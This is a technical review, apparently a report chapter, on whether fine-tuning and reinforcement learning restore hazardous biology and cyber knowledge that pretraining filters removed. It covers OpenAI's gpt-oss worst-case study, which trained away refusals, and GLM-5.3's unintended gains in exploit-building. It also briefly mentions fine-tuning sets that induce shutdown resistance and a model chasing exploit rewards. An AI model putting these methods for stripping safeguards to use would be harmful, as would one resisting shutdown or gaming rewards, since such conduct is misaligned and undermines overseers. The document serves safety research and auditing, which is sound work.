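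The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a fine-tuning set for a reasoning model in which safety examples make up 1.6% of the data. To produce these examples, the developers gave a model their safety policy along with each request and had it write several reasoning traces and answers. A second model discarded those that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. A third model rewrote the rest to read as general reasoning about safety rather than quotations from a policy.

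However, the developers kept some conversations in which an earlier turn contains forbidden content, to teach the model to recover and refuse. How much the model learns from the earlier turn depends on whether it is trained to predict that text or only the refusal. The step that discards bad traces also checks the model's conduct, so it could keep a refusal whose reasoning contains a hazardous fact.

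*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) deliberately trains a model on hazardous answers. The researchers generated questions from hazard-related biology papers and used each question twice, once with a refusal and once with the real answer. A special marker token comes just before the real answer, and the model never learns to produce this marker itself. The model is meant to associate hazardous answers with the marker and refuse when it is absent, while still answering harmless questions on neighbouring subjects.

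This method would put the removed knowledge back into a model whose developer had filtered the pretraining data. It might work for a model behind a company's own interface, where users can't insert the marker, but anyone running an open-weight copy presumably could insert it. The method seems better suited to a model that already has the knowledge than to one whose developers tried to keep it out.

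Preference tuning raises a similar problem, because each pair includes an answer for the model to avoid, and when the request is dangerous, that answer may be hazardous. Training makes the model less likely to produce it, but later fine-tuning might undo that as quickly as it undid circuit breaking.

Deleting everything a hazard filter flags in these datasets would remove the refusal training along with the hazardous text. A sensible audit would therefore assess requests, reasoning and answers separately and record which of them the model is trained to predict. A dangerous request followed by a short refusal can stay, but a detailed answer needs a much stronger justification, even if it is included as an example of what not to do.

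### Designing an adequate audit

To show whether a fine-tuning dataset undoes a hazard filter, an audit would need a classifier that works on the dataset's formats, experts to check the classifier, and a training experiment to measure the effect.

The classifier has to work on short texts. An auditor should test it on labelled questions, question-and-answer pairs and reasoning traces, and report missed items and false alarms separately for each format. The classifier should read a question together with its answer, because each may look harmless alone, and it should read long traces in pieces. Rewriting papers already labelled as hazardous into exam questions is an easy way to make test items, but some items should come from sources that the classifier's developers never used. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* acknowledges that one of its tests is not independent because the training data included other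 examples from the same collection. Glarou and Jaggi note a similar problem in their suppression experiments, where one classifier chose both the training text and some of the test text, so the same classification errors may affect both.

Experts then need to read a random sample of the flagged items and another of the unflagged ones. If a classifier flags a share $f$ of $N$ items, and experts judge a share $p$ of the flagged sample and a share $q$ of the unflagged sample to be hazardous, the estimated number of hazardous items is

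$$H = N\,[\,fp + (1 - f)\,q\,]$$

Suppose a dataset has a million question-and-answer pairs and the classifier flags 2% of them. If experts read 1,000 flagged pairs and find that 300 are hazardous, the flagged part contains about 6,000 hazardous pairs. Finding none in a sample of $n$ items gives an upper limit of about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. So if the experts read 1,000 unflagged pairs and find no hazardous ones, up to 0.3% of the unflagged pairs, or about 2,900, could still be hazardous. Without the unflagged sample, the auditor could not put a limit on how many hazardous pairs the classifier missed. For mid-training data, the auditor should count tokens instead of items because documents vary widely in length.

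The experts also need a clear definition of what counts as hazardous. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse the right biology questions, offers a reasonable starting point. It divides biology into three sets. The narrowest is a very small share of the field, related to catastrophic risks, which the paper proposes excluding from training data. A broader set covers other dual-use concerns, and the last contains ordinary biology that a model should never refuse to discuss. An audit that counted both of the first two sets as hazardous would flag much more of the data and tempt developers to remove a lot of useful science.

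Reading the data isn't enough to predict what it will do to a model. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built thousands of small fine-tuning sets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in unrelated ways. Machine learning researchers who read samples predicted the change correctly 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and a leading language model did so 86% of the time. The study tested changes in behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. Facts are easier to spot in the data, but a reader still can't tell whether the model will retain a fact or be able to use it.

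To test whether the flagged items in a dataset teach hazardous knowledge, an auditor should train copies of the same filtered model on three versions of the dataset: the full set, the set without the flagged items, and the set without an equal number of randomly chosen items on similar subjects and in similar formats. If removing the flagged items lowers the hazard score more than removing the random ones does, the flagged items were supplying knowledge. The random removal is needed because the score could also fall if the model saw less science or had less practice with questions. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues released would be suitable for this test.

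WMDP is not sensitive enough to detect a small effect. On the 868 questions that are hard to guess, two models' scores would have to differ by around 4.5 points to be clearly distinguishable in a single comparison. Testing both models on the same questions lowers this threshold somewhat, but a fine-tuning set with a few thousand hazardous pairs might produce a much smaller difference. A more sensitive test would use new questions about the specific facts in the flagged items, worded differently and kept private. This would also rule out copied questions as the reason for a higher score.

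Data attribution, which estimates how much each piece of training text contributed to a model's performance, could help find what the classifier missed. *Bergson* (2026), which presents a software library for data attribution, fine-tuned the strongly filtered Deep Ignorance model on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from WMDP's biology papers. It then estimated which tokens raised or lowered the model's score on the WMDP questions that are hard to guess. An auditor could do the same with an ordinary fine-tuning set and check whether the classifier flagged the most influential passages. If many were not flagged, experts should read them, since they may contain hazardous facts or may simply be good practice for multiple-choice tests.

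## gpt-oss: reinforcement learning after a pretraining filter

OpenAI filtered hazardous text out of the pretraining data for its two open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, and then trained the models heavily with RL. Before the release, the company also tested how far additional RL could raise the larger model's skills in biology and cybersecurity.

### What OpenAI filtered

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI removed harmful material from the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o. The card doesn't explain how those filters work, how many documents they removed or how often they make mistakes. The pretraining text came to trillions of tokens, with a focus on science, technology and code, so even a small miss rate would leave a lot of hazardous material.

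*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the research paper released with the models, reports that OpenAI also downsampled several biology-related datasets by a factor of about two. Downsampling is much blunter than filtering because it reduces harmless and hazardous text alike across a whole dataset.

OpenAI says much less about the later stages. Post-training used problems from coding, mathematics, science and other subjects, and taught the models to search the web, open pages and run Python code. The card describes training the models to refuse dangerous requests at this stage, but it doesn't describe a hazard filter for the problems or for the pages that the browsing tool returned. It doesn't mention mid-training. OpenAI gives little detail about its data in general, so its omission of a filter is weaker evidence that none was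 used than the same omission by Ai2.

OpenAI also chose not to train the models' written reasoning directly, so that developers could monitor it for misbehaviour. The reasoning can therefore contain material that the final answer would withhold, and developers who collect gpt-oss traces as fine-tuning data could include that material.

### What a reward can teach

Fine-tuning can teach a model a fact by showing it the fact. In RL, the model has to come up with the fact itself. The basic rule, called the policy gradient, is

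$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \big[ A(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big]$$

where $x$ is a problem, $y$ is one attempt at it, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ writes that attempt. $J$ is the average score that training tries to raise. $A$ is the attempt's advantage, which in a common version is its score minus the average score of all attempts at the same problem. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over attempts that the model itself writes. In words, training makes attempts that score above average more likely and the others less likely.

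RL therefore can't reward a fact that the model never writes. Suppose a filtered model has to name the liver enzyme that breaks down most of the caffeine a person drinks, and it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of writing the right name in any one attempt. With 128 attempts, the most that Microsoft AI used, the chance of at least one success is about 0.13%. Otherwise, every attempt fails, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. If the chance per attempt were 1 in 100, at least one attempt would succeed 72% of the time, and training could build on it. RL can amplify whatever an imperfect filter left behind, but it does very little to restore facts that the filter removed completely.

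Multiple-choice questions are an exception because a model can guess. Attempts that happen to pick the right option score above average, so RL can teach the answers to a model that knows nothing about the subject. Picking one of four options takes two bits, so the answer key to all 1,273 biology questions in WMDP holds only about 2,500 bits, as much as two or three sentences of plain text. Learning the key would make WMDP useless as a test of the model, but the answers alone would be little use to anyone planning an attack.

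### Facts from prompts and tools

An RL task can also supply a fact directly in the model's context. A task to find the error in a laboratory protocol has to include the protocol, and a browsing tool can return a page that the filter removed from the pretraining data.

As in fine-tuning on tool-use records, developers normally exclude such text from the training loss. For an attempt that mixes the model's own words with text from tools, the update becomes

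$$\sum_t m_t\, A(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $m_t$ is 1 if the model wrote that token and 0 if a tool returned it. The model didn't choose the words on a web page, so rewarding or penalising it for them would only add noise. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to use a search engine, found that they performed better with this exclusion than without it.

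The exclusion also matters for a hazard filter because, without it, every successful attempt would train the model to reproduce the pages it had opened. RL with a browser would then partly become pretraining on unfiltered web text. OpenAI doesn't say whether it excluded tool text when training gpt-oss, though it would be surprising if it hadn't.

But the exclusion doesn't cover what the model writes after reading a page. If the model copies the enzyme's name into its reasoning and then answers correctly, training makes those words more likely. At first this happens only when the page is in the model's context, so the model mainly learns to copy from a good source. If the same fact keeps coming up, the model may eventually answer without searching, and rewarding that answer would help store the fact in its parameters.

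This route probably restores much less knowledge than an unfiltered mid-training mix. The model trains only on the passages it restates, and most of those restatements depend on having the page in context. How often RL makes a model remember a fact it looked up is an open question, and OpenAI's study doesn't measure it.

RL can make a filter less useful even if no new fact enters the parameters, because it teaches the model to find and use information. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could already use a hazard-related abstract in the prompt, and a model trained to browse can find such an abstract on its own.

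### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A model with a latent ability should do badly when $k$ is 1 and much better when $k$ is in the hundreds.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case that RL makes models more reliable on problems they can already solve, rather than able to solve new ones. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with a single attempt, but with more attempts the original models caught up and then solved more problems. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces from a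 stronger model did let a model solve problems it could not solve before. If the same holds for hazardous knowledge, traces written by an unfiltered model are a bigger threat to a filter than RL is.

The main evidence that RL can teach a model new abilities comes from *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025). Nvidia researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 RL steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles, and it solved some kinds of puzzle that the original model had failed on every attempt. The researchers argue that earlier studies stopped training too soon and used too narrow a range of tasks.

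These findings conflict less than they seem to. The clearest new abilities in *ProRL* were on puzzles whose rules appear in the prompt, so the model had to learn a procedure, not recall an obscure fact. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) also found real gains from RL in controlled experiments with artificial problems, mostly on tasks just beyond what the model could already do. RL carried a skill over to a new setting only if the model had had at least a little exposure to that setting in pretraining.

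None of these three studies used hazardous subjects or a filtered model, so applying their findings here is an inference. RL can probably build new procedures from knowledge a model already has, but it is much less likely to supply a missing fact about a particular virus. The main worry is that the filter leaves a small amount of hazardous knowledge in the model, which RL then makes reliable.

### OpenAI's worst-case training

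Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as a skilled attacker could. They assumed the attacker could spend millions of dollars on computing and collect specialist data, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. They used the RL system that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models.

The researchers first rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to zero without much damage to the model's other skills. They then trained one version on biology and another on cybersecurity.

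OpenAI gave the biology version a web browser and trained it on tasks from public test sets, including the biology and chemistry questions in WMDP, from internal question sets, and from the browsing tasks behind its Deep Research product. It also had o3, a stronger OpenAI model, insert mistakes into existing laboratory protocols for gpt-oss to find. OpenAI added these protocol tasks after METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and recommended training data closer to one of the tests.

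Public test sets make convenient RL tasks because their answers are easy to check. A developer with no harmful purpose could therefore use them and end up training a filtered model on the questions meant to test the filter. In this study, training on WMDP questions also meant that WMDP was no longer a fair test of the trained model, so there is no final score to compare with those from Deep Ignorance.

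Wallace and colleagues used four other biology tests instead. The table uses their paper's results to compare the specially trained gpt-oss with human experts and o3. At the time, o3 was the strongest model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" level of biological capability, the level at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Test | What it measures | Expert score | Trained gpt-oss against experts | Trained gpt-oss against o3 |
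|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory knowledge | 80% (consensus) | Below | One point above |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | Below | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below |

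The comparison with other open-weight models was closer. The trained gpt-oss was about level with Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 on ProtocolQA, and within the margin of error of all three competitors on Gryphon Free Response. It was clearly ahead only on TroubleshootingBench, where it had already been ahead before the extra training. The competitors had no extra training, and in OpenAI's own tests they had no browser, so these comparisons understate what an attacker could get from them.

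SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the trained gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. This is surprising for a model with filtered pretraining data, because some of the questions required knowledge that only a few experts have, though access to a browser could explain part of the result.

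### How much browsing contributed

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and the browsing tool, neither of which requires the model to store new facts. The clearest example is Gryphon Free Response. The released model scored zero on it because it refused to answer, so the later rise above the experts' score can't be read as knowledge gained in training.

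The paper reports that, on most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released model without browsing. The paper's written results don't give the number of points browsing added in biology, but OpenAI reports general scores for gpt-oss-120b with and without tools. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scores 80.1% without tools and 80.9% with them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test across many subjects, it scores 14.9% without tools and 19.0% with them. These scores are for the released model, and the tools may have included Python as well as a browser, so the gains are only a rough guide to what browsing could add on biology tests.

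gpt-oss may rely on browsing more than other models do. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it answered 16.8% correctly without browsing, compared with 23.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini. OpenAI attributes the lower score to the model's smaller size. A test that allows browsing can hide a gap in a model's own knowledge.

Another result suggests that the model lacked some of the knowledge. Wallace and colleagues had it answer the Tacit Knowledge questions many times and took its most common answer. This should have raised its score if it knew the answers but gave them unreliably, but the score didn't rise. However, a consistent misunderstanding would produce the same result, and the experts also found these questions hard.

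### The cyber security version

Training on cybersecurity had much less effect. Wallace and colleagues used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. The training may have slightly raised the score on professional-level challenges, but the change was within the margin of error. OpenAI reports that the model finished three points below o3. In five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

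The trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up on a promising approach too early or mishandling a slow command. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent, so training on a few hundred more tasks could improve it only a little.

The researchers also fine-tuned the model on successful attempts by a forerunner of o3, but this didn't raise its scores either. Those attempts were mostly at easier challenges, where gpt-oss may already have been about as skilled as the forerunner, so the result may not contradict Yue and colleagues' finding that training on a stronger model's traces can extend what a model can do.

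With enough attempts, the model could probably solve far more challenges than it solves reliably. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to its pass@k scores and estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. RL should be able to make this kind of latent ability reliable, but this training run barely did so. Training on a larger and more varied set of tasks might do better.

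OpenAI doesn't describe any filter for cybersecurity text, so the model had probably seen most of the public material in that field before RL. These results therefore can't show whether RL restores filtered knowledge.

### The comparison with o4-mini

The paper's only direct evidence on the effect of filtering is a comparison between gpt-oss and o4-mini, which perform similarly on general tests such as GPQA and AIME, a mathematics competition. OpenAI had not downsampled biology data in the same way for o4-mini. If the downsampling had worked, gpt-oss should have scored lower than o4-mini on biology. Wallace and colleagues trained o4-mini not to refuse, as they had gpt-oss, and the two models' biology scores were similar. They conclude that filtering brought no "easy wins".

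Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, is almost certainly referring to this when he writes that OpenAI's "negative results" are hard to reconcile with positive results from his own group and from Anthropic.

The details of OpenAI's comparison resolve most of the conflict. The paper identifies downsampling, not the CBRN filter, as the difference between the two models. OpenAI built that filter for GPT-4o, which came before o4-mini, and may well have used it for o4-mini too. If so, both models had the same hazard filter, and comparing them cannot show whether it worked. The caption to the results chart is more precise than the main text and reports a lack of effect only for downsampling.

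Halving a dataset should affect what a model knows much less than filtering it. Suppose a fact appears in five documents. If a developer drops half the documents at random, the chance that all five disappear is about 3%. If a hazard filter independently catches each relevant document with 95% probability, the chance is about 77%. The downsampling may not have removed any documents, since a developer can also halve a dataset's share by repeating it less often.

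The half-labelled experiment by Roland and colleagues supports this, since the models still learned most of what they could have about a subject when the filter missed half of the text on it. One would therefore expect halving the biology data to have a small or undetectable effect.

Other differences between the studies could matter as well:

- OpenAI compared two separate products that may differ in size, training data and much else, not otherwise identical models, so an effect of several points could go unnoticed.
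- WMDP tests background facts and closely matches the Deep Ignorance filter, while OpenAI's tests put more weight on troubleshooting and reasoning, which depend less on any one set of documents.
- OpenAI ran many of its biology tests with a browser. If gpt-oss and o4-mini could browse in this comparison too, they could have looked up facts missing from their parameters.
- The Deep Ignorance models had no RL. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million GPU-hours, about 135 times as many as one of their full runs, and included RL on science problems with access to the web.

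The last difference means that OpenAI's filter may have worked and later training may have reversed part of its effect. The published scores can't rule this out because they all come from post-trained models. Still, the downsampling is a sufficient and simpler explanation.

Wallace and colleagues also suggest that an attacker may not gain much quickly by continuing to pretrain gpt-oss on biology text. That is a reasonable inference for the kind of text that OpenAI halved, since having twice as much of it apparently made little difference to o4-mini. It doesn't follow for the documents that the CBRN filter removed. The researchers acknowledge that putting those documents back could raise the model's capabilities beyond what RL achieved, but they didn't test this.

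### What the study bounds

Wallace and colleagues deliberately tried to make gpt-oss dangerous, using better tools and more specialist data than most developers would use on biology. If RL on that scale left gpt-oss at about the level of o3, ordinary RL on general science problems would be unlikely to take it much further on the same tests. The result is only a rough upper bound for the RL stage, because they describe their training sets as fairly small and their tools as simple.

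The bound doesn't cover mid-training or long fine-tuning on new documents, which earlier evidence suggests are more likely to restore facts. METR notes that the threat model excluded a well-resourced company that retrains gpt-oss extensively and then releases the result. Its example is a biology start-up that might unintentionally increase the model's dangerous capabilities. Nobody tested this kind of retraining, although it is the easiest way to undo a filter.

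Outsiders also can't easily check OpenAI's conclusion that the trained model stayed below the High level. METR reports that OpenAI has internal thresholds for biology but didn't share them or the reasoning behind them. METR reviewed the study under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

The study is also from 2025. An attacker today could use much stronger models than o3 to write training tasks and reasoning traces. Newer open-weight models are also more capable to begin with, so the gpt-oss result is weak evidence of how dangerous the same training would make them.

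The extra training began after OpenAI had put gpt-oss through its normal RL, so the starting score already reflected any knowledge restored at that stage. To measure the effect of normal RL, OpenAI would need to test its own checkpoints from before and after that stage, without browsing and on questions that the model had not seen in training. To separate restored knowledge from better reasoning, it would also need to give the same RL to a matching model pretrained without the filter.

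## GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro: cyber tasks added and removed

In 2025, OpenAI's extra RL on capture-the-flag challenges barely changed gpt-oss's hacking skill. Two open-weight models from Beijing companies suggest that later-stage data mattered much more in 2026. Z.ai (Zhipu AI) trained GLM-5.3 partly on tasks that reward finding security flaws, and the model became much better at attacking software. Moonshot AI removed cyber material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's later-stage data and measured the difference.

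Neither company appears to have filtered cybersecurity material out of its pretraining data. The two models therefore show how much later-stage data adds to existing knowledge of hacking, but not how much it would restore in a model whose pretraining data had been filtered.

### Rewards for finding flaws

GLM-5.3 has the same 753-billion-parameter base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, so pretraining can't explain any difference between the two. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes every improvement to post-training.

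Z.ai used a larger and more varied set of RL environments than before. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai's developers couldn't build enough environments by hand, so AI agents built environments and, for some tasks, wrote the scoring rules. The coding tasks resembled long software engineering jobs. Z.ai also deliberately added data and environments that rewarded the model for finding security flaws.

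In the model card, Z.ai describes the resulting cyber skill as "emergent" and says it "developed faster than we expected". "Emergent" is a little misleading, since Z.ai had trained for part of that skill. Z.ai was surprised by how much better the model became at building exploits, which are programs or inputs that use a flaw to make software do what an attacker wants. The table gives Z.ai's own results, with Moonshot's Kimi K3 for comparison.

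| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (general work on a command line) | 81.0% | 88.2% | 88.3% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2% | 66.9% | 67.5% |
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% |
| ExploitBench (progress towards full control of a target) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% |
| ExploitGym, two-hour limit (exploits built, out of 869) | 29 | 105 | 36 |
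| ExploitGym, six-hour limit (exploits built, out of 869) | 39 | 130 | 70 |

GLM-5.3's score on CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, rose by 7.3 points, while its ExploitBench score more than doubled and its number of ExploitGym exploits more than tripled. The CyberGym increase was smaller partly because all eight models in Z.ai's comparison score between 77% and 85% on that test, which leaves little room for a large gain.

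The DeepLearning.AI article reports that Z.ai did not intend the rise in exploit-building, and attributes it to the model pursuing whatever rewards were available for exploiting flaws. If that is right, some environments rewarded exploits directly, perhaps without their designers realising it. A program can most easily check that a model has found a real flaw by making the model trigger it, which is the first step in exploiting it. Z.ai hasn't disclosed the training data, so outsiders can't tell whether the model practised building exploits or carried over what it had learned from finding flaws. In either case, a reviewer who judged the environments by their stated purpose would have underestimated what they taught.

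### GLM-5.3's delayed release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company gave selected security partners access in controlled environments during that time. The company also acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. The weights are now on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where the model's page shows about 410,000 downloads in a month.

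Outside tests broadly support Z.ai's claims. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The model refused none of the offensive tasks, so the two weeks of extra safety work seems to have added little protection. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, which Anthropic restricts access to because of its hacking skill. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading US systems.

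Anthropic's figures suggest a much smaller gap than ExploitBench, on which Z.ai reports a score of 76.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Results evidently vary a lot between exploit tests, which also matters when interpreting Moonshot's single in-house test.

### Kimi K3 before the changes

Moonshot released Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, in July 2026. The official baseline is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

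The two institutes used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The score measures how far the model gets, from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any task, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20.

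K3 did better against a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps and the best US models 28.5. The network had no active defenders and was built with a route for the attacker, so finishing the attack shows that a model can attack small, weakly defended systems. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

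Irregular reached a similar conclusion in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It found K3 more reliable over long tasks than the open-weight models it had tested before, but K3 had no verified successes on Irregular's harder set.

### What Moonshot removed

K3.1 Pro builds on K3 with much more training, including RL across hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot found that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as this training increased. It traced the improvement to security-related content in its general mid-training data and to security tasks in its RL mix. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), an article written partly with AI, gives the fullest account of Moonshot's announcement.

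Maier concludes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* likewise describes the material as becoming embedded naturally in both stages. This is plausible, because a large collection of code and bug reports contains many security fixes, and a large collection of programming tasks will include some that involve flaws. A developer could therefore add cyber material unintentionally, and such material is easier to overlook than Z.ai's deliberate additions.

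Moonshot removed the cyber material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. The announcement gives no information about the training data as a whole, as Maier notes, so outsiders can't judge how much Moonshot removed or how accurately it identified the material.

The company then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores of four models.

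| Model | Solved | Failed | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 19.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 14.3% | 18 |
| Version of K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% | 9.5% | 19 |

The removal lowered the score by 9.5 points and doubled the failure rate. Which figure sounds more impressive depends on the reader, so it helps to compare the loss with the improvement since K3:

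$$\frac{90.5 - 81.0}{90.5 - 33.3} = \frac{9.5}{57.2} \approx 17\%$$

Removing the cyber data eliminated about a sixth of the improvement. Points are harder to gain near the top of a scale, so odds, the ratio of successes to failures, may be a fairer measure. The odds were 0.5 for K3, 4.25 for the released model and 9.5 for the version trained with the cyber data. On a logarithmic scale of odds, the removal eliminated about 27% of the improvement.

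### A difference of perhaps two tasks

The last column of the table is inferred from the scores. All four scores are multiples of 1/21, and a test with fewer than 200 tasks could produce all four only if its number of tasks was a multiple of 21. If the test had 21 tasks, the scores of the two versions of K3.1 Pro differ by only two tasks.

A difference that small could easily be chance. With $n$ tasks, and treating the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is

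$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.905 \times 0.095 + 0.810 \times 0.190}{n}}$$

which comes to 10.7 points for 21 tasks, more than the difference itself. Moonshot would need about 100 tasks for a gap of 9.5 points to be clearly distinguishable from zero. Giving both versions the same tasks helps somewhat, but at 21 tasks it can't rescue a result that may depend on two of them. The rise from K3's 7 tasks to the released model's 17 is far too large to dismiss in this way.

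So the removal may have had no effect on exploit skill, or an effect considerably larger than 9.5 points. The best guess is a modest reduction, because removing practice at a skill should make a model worse at it, and the score moved in that direction.

Allowing three attempts also makes the two versions look more alike than they would with one. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, a 90.5% success rate within three attempts would mean a 54% chance of success per attempt, and 81.0% would mean 43%. Under the same assumptions, an attacker would need only four or five attempts with the released model to match three with the other version. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and the model may be unable to solve some however often it tries, so the attacker would probably need more attempts than that.

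Moonshot's test also seems easier than the official ExploitBench test. K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on a third of Moonshot's tasks and on none of ExploitBench's. A harder test might have shown a wider gap between the two versions, because neither would have scored so close to the maximum.

### Mid-training or reinforcement learning

Because Moonshot removed the mid-training content and the RL tasks together, its comparison can't show which stage contributed the skill. Finding out would take two more versions of the model, each with only one of the two removed.

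The drops in their scores might not add up to 9.5 points. Either source could be enough to teach the skill. Removing just one would then leave the score near 90%, and a developer who tried each removal separately would wrongly conclude that neither was worth making. Or RL might depend on the mid-training content, since it builds on what a model can already do, in which case removing either would lower the score to about 81%. The second seems somewhat more likely, but K3's pretraining had probably already supplied much of the background that RL needs.

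K3.1 Pro also inherited whatever K3 had learned, so the experiment resembles unfiltered pretraining followed by filtered later stages, one of the two combinations that Deep Ignorance did not include.

As in an audit of fine-tuning data, removing an equal amount of other coding data would have been a useful control, because the released model may simply have had less training in coding. Comparing the two versions' general coding scores would help to test this, and would show how much the removal reduced ordinary usefulness.

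### Why hacking is hard to separate from programming

Much of the knowledge behind biological weapons consists of facts that someone had to discover in a laboratory. A model can't work these out by reasoning alone, which helps explain why the Deep Ignorance filters could keep them out with little loss in general test scores.

A flaw in a program is different because it is present in the code, so a model can find it by reading carefully, without ever having seen a description of it. The model can also run the program, see what happens and try again. This requires an understanding of how software works, which a good programming assistant also needs. *XekRung Technical Report* (2026), which describes a cyber security model from Alibaba, lists software engineering, operating systems, compilers, network protocols and cryptography among the subjects that security work requires together. No developer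 would filter all of these subjects out of a coding model's training data.

Defence and attack also share many steps. A programmer who repairs a flaw has to understand how someone could trigger it, and usually writes a test that does so. The repair, the test and the discussion around them are ordinary software records. They contain much of the skill needed for an attack, but a filter strict enough to remove them would also remove good examples of debugging.

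Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that when Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws in open-source code, code reconstructed from the model's memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. Most public code is harmless, and a cyber filter would keep it in the training data. But a model that has memorized the repaired version of a program may be able to find the flaw by comparing that version with the one it has been given.

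Trends over time suggest the same. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, argues that recent cyber gains follow long-term trends and cites progress on a coding benchmark as an example. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* says the company plans as though each new model could reach its "High" level of cyber skill, which would be odd if it expected to control the skill through a few datasets. Trends are weak evidence, though, because developers have been adding cyber tasks over the same period.

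### Evidence that the skills can come apart

The strongest evidence against a tight link between general coding ability and the ability to attack software is the comparison between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. They are less than a point apart on both general coding tests in Z.ai's table, but GLM-5.3 leads by 22 points on ExploitBench and built nearly three times as many exploits within ExploitGym's two-hour limit.

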